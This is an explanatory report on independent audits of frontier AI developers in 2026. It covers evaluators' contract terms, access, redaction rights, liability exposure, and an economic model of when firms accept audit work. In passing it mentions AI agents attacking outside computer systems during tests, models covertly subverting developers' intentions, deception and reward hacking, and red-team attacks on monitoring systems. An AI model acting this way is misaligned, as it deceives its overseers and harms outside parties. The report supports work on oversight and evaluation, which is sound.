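# Independent evaluators' willingness to audit frontier AI models when liability is uncertain

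## Frontier AI audits, the firms that perform them and their customers

A frontier AI audit is an independent check of a leading AI developer's safety and security claims, using information the public cannot see. The developers include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The checkers, usually called evaluators, are mostly small non-profit organisations, though commercial firms have begun to join them. In the autumn of 2026 the developers, the White House and several state governments all called for more of this work. But an evaluator is free to decline it, and may not know who could sue it over a mistaken report or a test that causes damage, how far the job extends, or when it will be paid. No known survey or bidding record measures how willing evaluators are to take on the work, so the evidence has to come from the agreements they signed in 2026, the law, and older inspection and audit markets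 where firms faced much the same choice.

### What an evaluator does

Evaluation is the broadest term. Researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure a model's capabilities, for instance in hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, or examine the company's safety procedures. An evaluation can be quite narrow. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release, reduced the scope of its assessment, and got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

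In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit may include model tests, but it covers the whole company, including models that only staff use, protection against theft, and how managers make safety decisions.

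Embedded evaluation is an audit in which the evaluator's staff work on the developer's premises and in its systems. The leading example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In October 2026, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

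METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good example of a complete review. One section of the report covered automated R&D, the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data, and METR's task was to judge whether this evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions. In a pilot review the year before, METR had received such evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

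METR released two public documents on November 5. The shorter, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The longer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its central estimate, as quoted by the commentator Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used a contractual right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

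Some reviews are critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. In each case, the evaluator publishes a judgement about another organisation's product under its own name, and third parties may act on it.

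### Liability, caps, indemnities and insurance

An evaluator's judgement can be wrong, and its tests can cause damage. Liability is the legal duty to pay for another person's loss. An evaluator can be liable to its client for breaking the contract or working carelessly. It can also face third-party claims, which come from people it has no contract with, such as an investor who relied on the report or the owner of a computer system that a test disrupted.

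Evaluators can limit or pass on that exposure in a few ways. A liability cap is a contract clause that limits what one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is one party's promise to pay the other's losses or legal costs. Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions insurance, covers claims of negligent professional work.

An invented case shows how these fit together. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 under a contract that caps its liability at the fee. Its report misses a flaw. The developer loses $20 million, and an outside business loses $5 million and sues the evaluator. The cap holds the developer's claim down to $500,000, unless the evaluator did something that a court will not let a contract excuse, such as fraud. It does nothing about the outside business, which never signed the contract. If a court awards that business its $5 million,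 the evaluator must find the money somewhere:

- from the developer, if the developer gave an indemnity that covers this kind of claim and can afford to honour it;
- from an insurer, if the evaluator holds a policy with a high enough limit and no exclusion that applies;
- otherwise from its own reserves.

A developer may also want an indemnity from the evaluator, which is a promise to pay for any leak of the developer's secrets. If a small organisation signs one, a failure in its own security could put it out of business.

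### The suppliers

Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide in the field. Fathom campaigns for independent verification organizations, private bodies that a state would license to check AI developers. The best-known suppliers are far smaller than the companies they examine. CNBC (2026) reported, citing METR's website, that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

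METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. The two sums are not directly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. Still, the increase is large compared with what METR had said it could use. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total.

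Almost none of this is fee income. METR is funded by donations and says that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from employees of the frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. An evaluator that charges no fee cannot raise its price to cover a legal risk, but it can negotiate better terms, bear the risk with donors' money, or decline the audit.

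SecureBio and Transluce, a research organisation that also evaluates models, are non-profits too. Apollo Research is often mentioned with them, but its legal form is less clear. CNBC grouped it with METR and Transluce and said only that such evaluators "mostly operate as nonprofits".

Commercial evaluators are younger and more varied. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Irregular specialises in AI security. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting group Accenture. In September, Anthropic announced that it would embed Faculty's staff and would itself pay for their work. NPR pointed out that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers under a separate business relationship.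 Neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

Accenture is a consultancy, although CNBC misleadingly describes it as one of the "larger accounting and auditing firms" in the field. The large accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) would bring far more staff and long experience of lawsuits over their audit opinions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does not list any of these four firms as evaluators. It lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in early discussions.

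Money alone may not enlarge this group quickly. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the AI companies during their careers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. An evaluator that hires only people without such ties has few candidates.

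### The customers

Most of the work so far has been done for developers that wanted it. They are customers only loosely, since METR accepts no compensation for its assessments. The early arrangements were informal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement on METR's website that it had piloted "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and that third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access.

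Evaluators can test publicly available models without a customer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, for example, lists METR's reports on the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". Auditing a company's internal safeguards, however, depends on the developer's consent and terms.

Governments buy a smaller share of audits. METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, to support its methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The contract brings in a small part of METR's income. METR's website lists Britain's AI Security Institute as both a partner and a funder. Unlike a developer, a government that buys a test is not paying for a judgement on itself.

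Few developers are legally required to obtain an audit yet. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, one on standards for independent verification organizations and one that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked experts to advise by November on whether the state should make embedded evaluation compulsory, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would bring verification organizations into federal law.

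Requiring audits by law would make demand for them steadier, but might also lead developers to seek less thorough ones. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement are more likely to do the minimum. A law that requires developers to obtain audits also does not by itself require any evaluator to perform them.

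### Why demand rose in autumn 2026

The immediate cause was a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems during tests. In an essay published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. By October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, CNBC reported.

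On September 29 President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document signed by executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Among other steps, the companies commit to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Accord has no clause on who the auditor should be, what standard it should apply or who should pay. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so an evaluator could not enforce it if a developer narrowed the job or delayed payment.

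More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. They asked developers to choose evaluators that keep full editorial control, and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to the Finnish foreign ministry.

Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator might ask after an unfavourable report, "is my business going to dry up?"

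### Assurance levels and the shortage of auditors

Audits can differ greatly in how much they prove, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and covers more of the company.

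AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on what the company tells it, and assesses risk across the whole organisation. The paper proposes this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

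The level of an audit affects the evaluator's legal risk as well as its workload. An auditor at AAL-1 can state openly that it relied on the developer's word. Such a statement offers less protection at AAL-2, because the auditor has checked more for itself and readers have more reason to depend on its findings. The paper does not quantify this difference in risk, but it recommends legal protection for good-faith auditing.

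Brundage and colleagues list expanding the supply of auditors quickly without losing quality as one of the four most urgent challenges. They propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates, and suggest consortia or subcontracting where no single organisation has all the expertise an audit needs. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an AI insurance company, so the case for more auditing comes partly from people whose organisations would do the work or profit from it. Because an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, they want a demanding schedule of periodic deep assessments, fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

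METR's six-person team at Anthropic makes up more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff. As a rough estimate, a team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take 36 people, most of whom would need to know how to examine a frontier developer from the inside.

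## The contract terms evaluators accepted in 2026

A signed agreement is the best direct evidence of what an evaluator will accept, because the evaluator could have refused. By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced arrangements with six evaluators: METR (which works with both), SecureBio, Faculty, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

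No full contract appears to be public. The best account of Anthropic's terms is an October 15 Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Another Reuters report, in The Indian Express, covers the bargaining. For OpenAI, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives one evaluator's terms in detail, and commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the announcements about the other three evaluators. A dash in the table means the listed source does not give that term. The entries on METR's pay come instead from *Featured Research*, a web page where METR says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments.

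| Agreement | Length and staff | Access | Pay | Publication and redaction | If they disagree | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | No end date given; six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | None | No veto; narrow redactions | METR can question redactions in public | CNA |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | – | One chapter of the August risk report | – | Anthropic must approve publication | – | CNA |
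| Anthropic and Faculty | – | Still under discussion in October | – | Still under discussion in October | – | The Indian Express |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months; six people | Selected models, training data and staff | – | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can ask for redactions | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | Transluce |
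| OpenAI and METR | – | Records and checkpoints from one large training run | None | – | – | Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | – | Model internals during training | – | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers | – | Mowshowitz |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports and they can object publicly. Those in the top tier, so far only METR, have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

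METR's terms are the most favourable any evaluator is known to have obtained. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. METR can describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend.

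Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

SecureBio accepted much weaker terms and cannot publish without permission. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. That prospect gives an evaluator a reason to accept a weak first contract, but it could also make the evaluator reluctant to upset the company before the second one.

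Faculty's work is to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic named it in September as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. Faculty was therefore willing to be named publicly before it knew the main terms. A large commercial group like Accenture can probably take that risk more easily than a small non-profit.

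Anthropic also expects evaluators to be independent of it. For example, they must not hold its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, with a separate task for each organisation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

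Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The Apollo researchers' access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and particular periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which also relays TechCrunch. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold or redact data merely because they might be unfavourable.

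Under the most unusual term, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told an Apollo researcher that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo could look for evidence in the training data. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer said.

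Some protection against hearsay is reasonable, since an engineer may be wrong or know only part of what happened. But the rule is most restrictive when an employee knows something nobody wrote down, which is also when an interview is most useful.

Transluce's job is shorter, lasting six weeks from early December. Its staff will review the tests that OpenAI runs after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They will also see the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe, and they can run some of their own tests.

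Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. OpenAI also approves the staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the OpenAI group, and Transluce describes no route to an outside arbitrator.

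Transluce has editorial control of its report, except that it can't publish results about internal-only models. The board committee, but not the public, would learn of a serious flaw in such a model. Transluce accepted this restriction for a pilot. The two sides plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the terms.

METR's work at OpenAI is less settled. OpenAI announced that it and METR "intend to conduct" two assessments. In the first, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training that rewards a model's successful attempts). METR would set its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources. The second would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, and OpenAI described it as only preliminarily agreed.

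Goodfire's agreement is the weakest evidence about willingness to audit. Its researchers will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for an audience of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but a company that helps a developer debug its models doesn't face the same risks as one that publishes a verdict on them.

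### From approval to redaction

These terms are better for evaluators than the ones OpenAI used before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offered to pay all the testers, in money or in free use of its models, though some declined the money. It said that payment never depended on the results.

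OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. Testers could use their work in non-commercial research, but only if they submitted it for written approval before any publication or disclosure. Confidential information included models that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, the outputs of those models, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

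A developer with an approval right can stop a report altogether, while one with a redaction right can remove parts of it but can't stop the evaluator from publishing the rest. The difference matters to the evaluator's standing, because readers will hold the evaluator responsible for whatever appears under its name.

A redaction right with no limits can still do a lot of damage, as METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic showed. METR examined the company's data from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had internal benchmark scores, figures on computing power and staffing, and about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded especially sensitive topics. In return, according to Zvi, Anthropic could redact anything in the report. METR submitted about 100 pages. METR could tell readers what kind of access it had,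 that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

METR could still criticise Anthropic. It wrote that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But readers could not check much of METR's argument for themselves.

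Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. His argument is serious, and it shows why the disagreement will keep coming back, because the best evidence about a dangerous capability is often what a competitor would most like to have.

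McCandlish said this review was separate from the embedded programme, so we can't infer from the November redactions how Anthropic will use the narrower right it agreed to in October. It is unclear whether the new categories would have protected the same evidence, because data on how efficiently a company trains its models are not obviously details of model architecture.

OpenAI's terms also changed during the year. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators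 could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. By November, Apollo and Transluce could tell readers how redactions had affected their conclusions.

METR's commitments also grew in steps. Its *Updates* page records that one employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in a test published in March. Seven months later METR had six people at the company, even though it had published its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report in between.

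### The bargaining in October

In September, Anthropic's Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people who knew about the private talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still demanding tight control over what evaluators published.

The companies worried about trade secrets and about evaluators' staff taking what they learned to rivals. One of the sources said that two safeguards were under discussion: having company employees observe the embedded teams at work, and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second would be expensive for a small organisation. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so it is unlikely that both contracts bar the whole organisation from working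 at another company at the same time. They could still bar individuals from doing so, in which case METR would need a separate team for each developer.

One source said that by October 8, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic announced its terms with METR a week later. Reuters did not explain what had changed in the talks. METR published its own proposals on October 14, too late to have caused the change, but it may have made the same points in private. The companies' public promises probably helped the evaluators, who could point out that Amodei had already conceded the principle.

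The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said seeking significant control over publications did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It had told evaluators it already knew that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked and built a relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

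OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its earlier contracts, which required written approval, and with the summer pilot, in which evaluators could not disclose redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI may have been describing its new policy rather than its past practice.

Anthropic's reply matters for the supply of evaluators because it gives the weakest publication rights to newcomers, and the field can't grow without them. A university group or accounting firm that wanted to start auditing would have to begin on terms that METR no longer works under.

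In its October proposals, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. In their September letter, researchers and evaluators had also asked for protection from retaliation. The autumn agreements meet some of these requests. Transluce can report the limits on its access, and METR can openly dispute Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI's terms do not clearly provide for private interviews, and Transluce's account gives no deadline for OpenAI to finish its redactions. If there is none, a developer could delay a report until it no longer mattered, without formally blocking it.

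### The dispute over employee-level access

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but several critics said that OpenAI's November terms fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

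Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a safety concern would presumably hesitate to approach Apollo under these terms. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and an evaluator can hardly ask for the right people in advance if it doesn't know what it is missing.

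Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company dismissed him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz was more positive. He thought the partners were credible and the investigations valuable, and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he agreed that the terms did not meet the promise.

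OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to other employees and could use a process to get statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the wording of the promise, and Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees with them. It wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, but signed anyway. So at least some evaluators will accept much less than they want if they can say so publicly and have some prospect of better terms later.

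### What the published terms leave out

Transluce's account covers access, pay, staff, disputes and publication. It does not mention an indemnity, a liability cap or insurance, or explain what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. The accounts of the Apollo, Goodfire and METR agreements cited here do not mention liability either, and neither do the reports on Anthropic's arrangements with METR, SecureBio and Faculty.

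The contracts may still have such clauses. Liability terms are routine in commercial agreements, and evaluators may not have mentioned them because they didn't think readers would care, or because they weren't allowed to publish them. The contract language that OpenAI released in 2025 made the agreement's terms confidential. Transluce has clearly been free to describe many of its terms, but a similar confidentiality clause could cover the rest.

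OpenAI's contract excerpts required the tester to take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect confidential information. If information leaked, the two sides could easily disagree about what had been reasonable, and the excerpts don't limit what the tester might owe. But OpenAI chose the excerpts to illustrate its rules on publication and confidentiality, so the same contracts could cap liability elsewhere.

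We therefore can't tell from the public evidence whether evaluators accepted uncertain liability or negotiated it away. The published terms are consistent with Transluce having a full indemnity from OpenAI or none at all. If it has a full indemnity, its decision to sign is little evidence of how it would respond to an open-ended risk. If it has none, it has accepted a good deal of risk for no fee.

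### Evaluators that did not sign

No known public account names an evaluator that refused one of these agreements or withdrew from negotiations. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because an evaluator that hopes to work with a developer later has little reason to announce a failed negotiation, and a non-disclosure agreement may forbid it. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's four agreements how many organisations it approached.

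Evaluators have also refused in smaller ways. Some of OpenAI's earlier testers turned down payment, and SecureBio cut back its assessment of Astra when it had only a few days. Evaluators may often respond to poor terms by doing less rather than leaving.

Another reason signed agreements overstate willingness is that the developers choose whom to ask. They are likely to approach organisations they already know and that seem likely to agree. METR had worked with both companies for years, and Apollo had done earlier research with OpenAI. The developers may never have approached the firms that worry most about lawsuits. This selection can also hide willing evaluators, since a capable firm that nobody invited would leave no record.

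An evaluator may also accept terms it dislikes because the developer controls the access it needs. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost". When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

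Most of the evaluators that signed are non-profits, and METR and Transluce took no fee. Their decisions are weak evidence of what a commercial firm would accept, because it has to cover its costs and satisfy its insurer. The two jobs of known length were also short, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. An organisation might accept vague terms for a six-week pilot but refuse them for a legally required annual audit.

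## How a firm decides whether to take an audit

A firm offered an audit will usually compare it with the other work its staff could do. To be worth accepting, the contract must leave the firm at least as well off as declining it would, a condition economists call a participation constraint. For ordinary work, the fee minus the cost of the job must be at least what the same staff would earn for the firm on other jobs.

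Legal exposure adds two costs that may never arise. If someone sues, the firm has to pay lawyers even when it wins, and if it loses it has to pay damages too. The firm can compare these uncertain costs with the fee by multiplying each amount by its probability, so that a 5% chance of a $1 million bill counts as $50,000. The audit can also bring in future business or drive it away. The firm therefore accepts if

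F − C − qL − pD + V ≥ A

where

- F is the fee and C is the cost of the work;
- q is the chance of a lawsuit and L is the cost of defending it;
- p is the chance that a court orders the firm to pay damages and D is the amount;
- V is the effect on future business, which may be negative;
- A is what the firm could earn elsewhere.

METR takes no fee, so F is zero and the left-hand side can be positive only if V is large. For a non-profit like METR, V has to include what its staff and donors think the audit does for public safety, and reasonable people could value that very differently.

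More careful work raises C but should lower p, though how much it lowers p depends partly on the judge. Bigus and Georgiou modelled auditors who face judges with hindsight bias, the tendency to think after a failure that it was foreseeable. In their model, mild bias makes auditors work harder than is efficient. When the bias is strong, satisfying the judge costs too much, so auditors do less work and accept that they may have to pay damages. An evaluator that approved an AI model shortly before a disaster could easily face a strongly biased judge.

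### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an audit pays $2 million and costs $1.5 million to carry out, leaving the firm $500,000. The firm estimates a 5% chance of spending $1.5 million on its defence and a 1% chance of a $200 million judgment. It has no insurance, liability cap or indemnity. For simplicity, the audit doesn't affect future business and the staff have no other paid work.

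A firm with $2 billion in assets could pay the whole judgment. Its expected legal costs are $75,000 for lawyers and $2 million for damages, or $2.075 million in total. The job leaves only $500,000 to cover them, so the firm would lose $1.575 million on average and declines the audit.

A small evaluator that would have $5 million left after paying its lawyers can lose only that amount, even if a court orders it to pay $200 million. The 1% chance of a judgment therefore has an expected cost of $50,000 instead of $2 million. The evaluator's expected legal costs come to $125,000, so it is $375,000 ahead on average and accepts the same audit on the same terms.

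The large firm would accept the audit if it thought the chance of a judgment was below about 0.21%. At that probability, the expected loss from a $200 million judgment equals the $425,000 the firm has left after expected defence costs. The table shows each firm's average result at three probabilities.

| Chance of a $200 million judgment | Firm with $2 billion | Firm with $5 million |
|---|---|---|
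| 0.1% | Gains $225,000 | Gains $420,000 |
| 1% | Loses $1.575 million | Gains $375,000 |
| 5% | Loses $9.575 million | Gains $175,000 |

The large firm's decision depends on whether the true figure is closer to 0.1% or 5%. The small evaluator accepts the audit in every case, even at 5%, where it would lose every lawsuit brought against it.

### Evaluators with little to lose

At a 1% chance of a judgment, a firm with less than $42.5 million to lose accepts this audit and a firm with more declines it, because 1% of $42.5 million is the $425,000 left after defence costs. Some firms may therefore still accept audits under unlimited liability, but they may be the ones that could not pay for a serious mistake.

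Those evaluators can also charge less. The small one breaks even at a fee of $1.625 million, while the large firm needs $3.575 million. The $1.95 million difference is the expected value of the damages that the small evaluator would leave unpaid (1% of $195 million), so potential victims in effect fund the lower fee.

Financial auditors can be partly compensated for liability risk through their fees. Dye (1993), in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, showed in a model that an audit fee reflects both the information in the audit and the claim that users of the accounts have on the auditor's wealth if the work proves substandard. A wealthy auditor can therefore charge for something like insurance along with its opinion.

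An AI developer has less reason to pay for this insurance. If the likely victims are strangers, the extra $1.95 million in expected compensation would go to them, and the developer would get little in return for the higher fee. A developer that expected to be sued alongside its evaluator might still want an evaluator that could pay a share of the damages. But a developer choosing mainly on price would hire the small evaluator.

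A firm can also choose how much it has to lose. In *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, Dye (1995) modelled what happens when auditors can incorporate to shield part of their wealth from lawsuits. In the model, the wealthiest auditors incorporate, move wealth out of their corporations and earn more than before, while the least wealthy earn less or leave the market. This fits the idea that having little to lose had been an advantage, which incorporation let richer auditors copy. A large consulting group might similarly sign AI audits through a subsidiary with few assets, though its own name would still be attached to the work.

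The example probably overstates how easily a small non-profit would accept an audit, because it assumes that a bankrupt organisation loses only its money. Suppose the founders regard closure as a further loss equivalent to $50 million, because nobody else would continue their research. A 1% chance of closure then adds $500,000 to the expected cost, which turns the average gain of $375,000 into a loss of $125,000. The founders should then decline, even though the organisation owns very little.

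An evaluator also becomes more likely to refuse an audit as it grows, because it has more to lose, and one that was hardly worth suing in 2024 could have a lot to protect by 2026. Donors have committed roughly $71 million to METR, which is above the example's threshold of $42.5 million, although a court might not be able to reach all of it.

### Unknown probabilities

So far, the firm has known how likely each outcome is. Economists often call this situation "risk" and use "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown. Evaluators of frontier AI face ambiguity about lawsuits because the field is too young to have a useful record of past claims.

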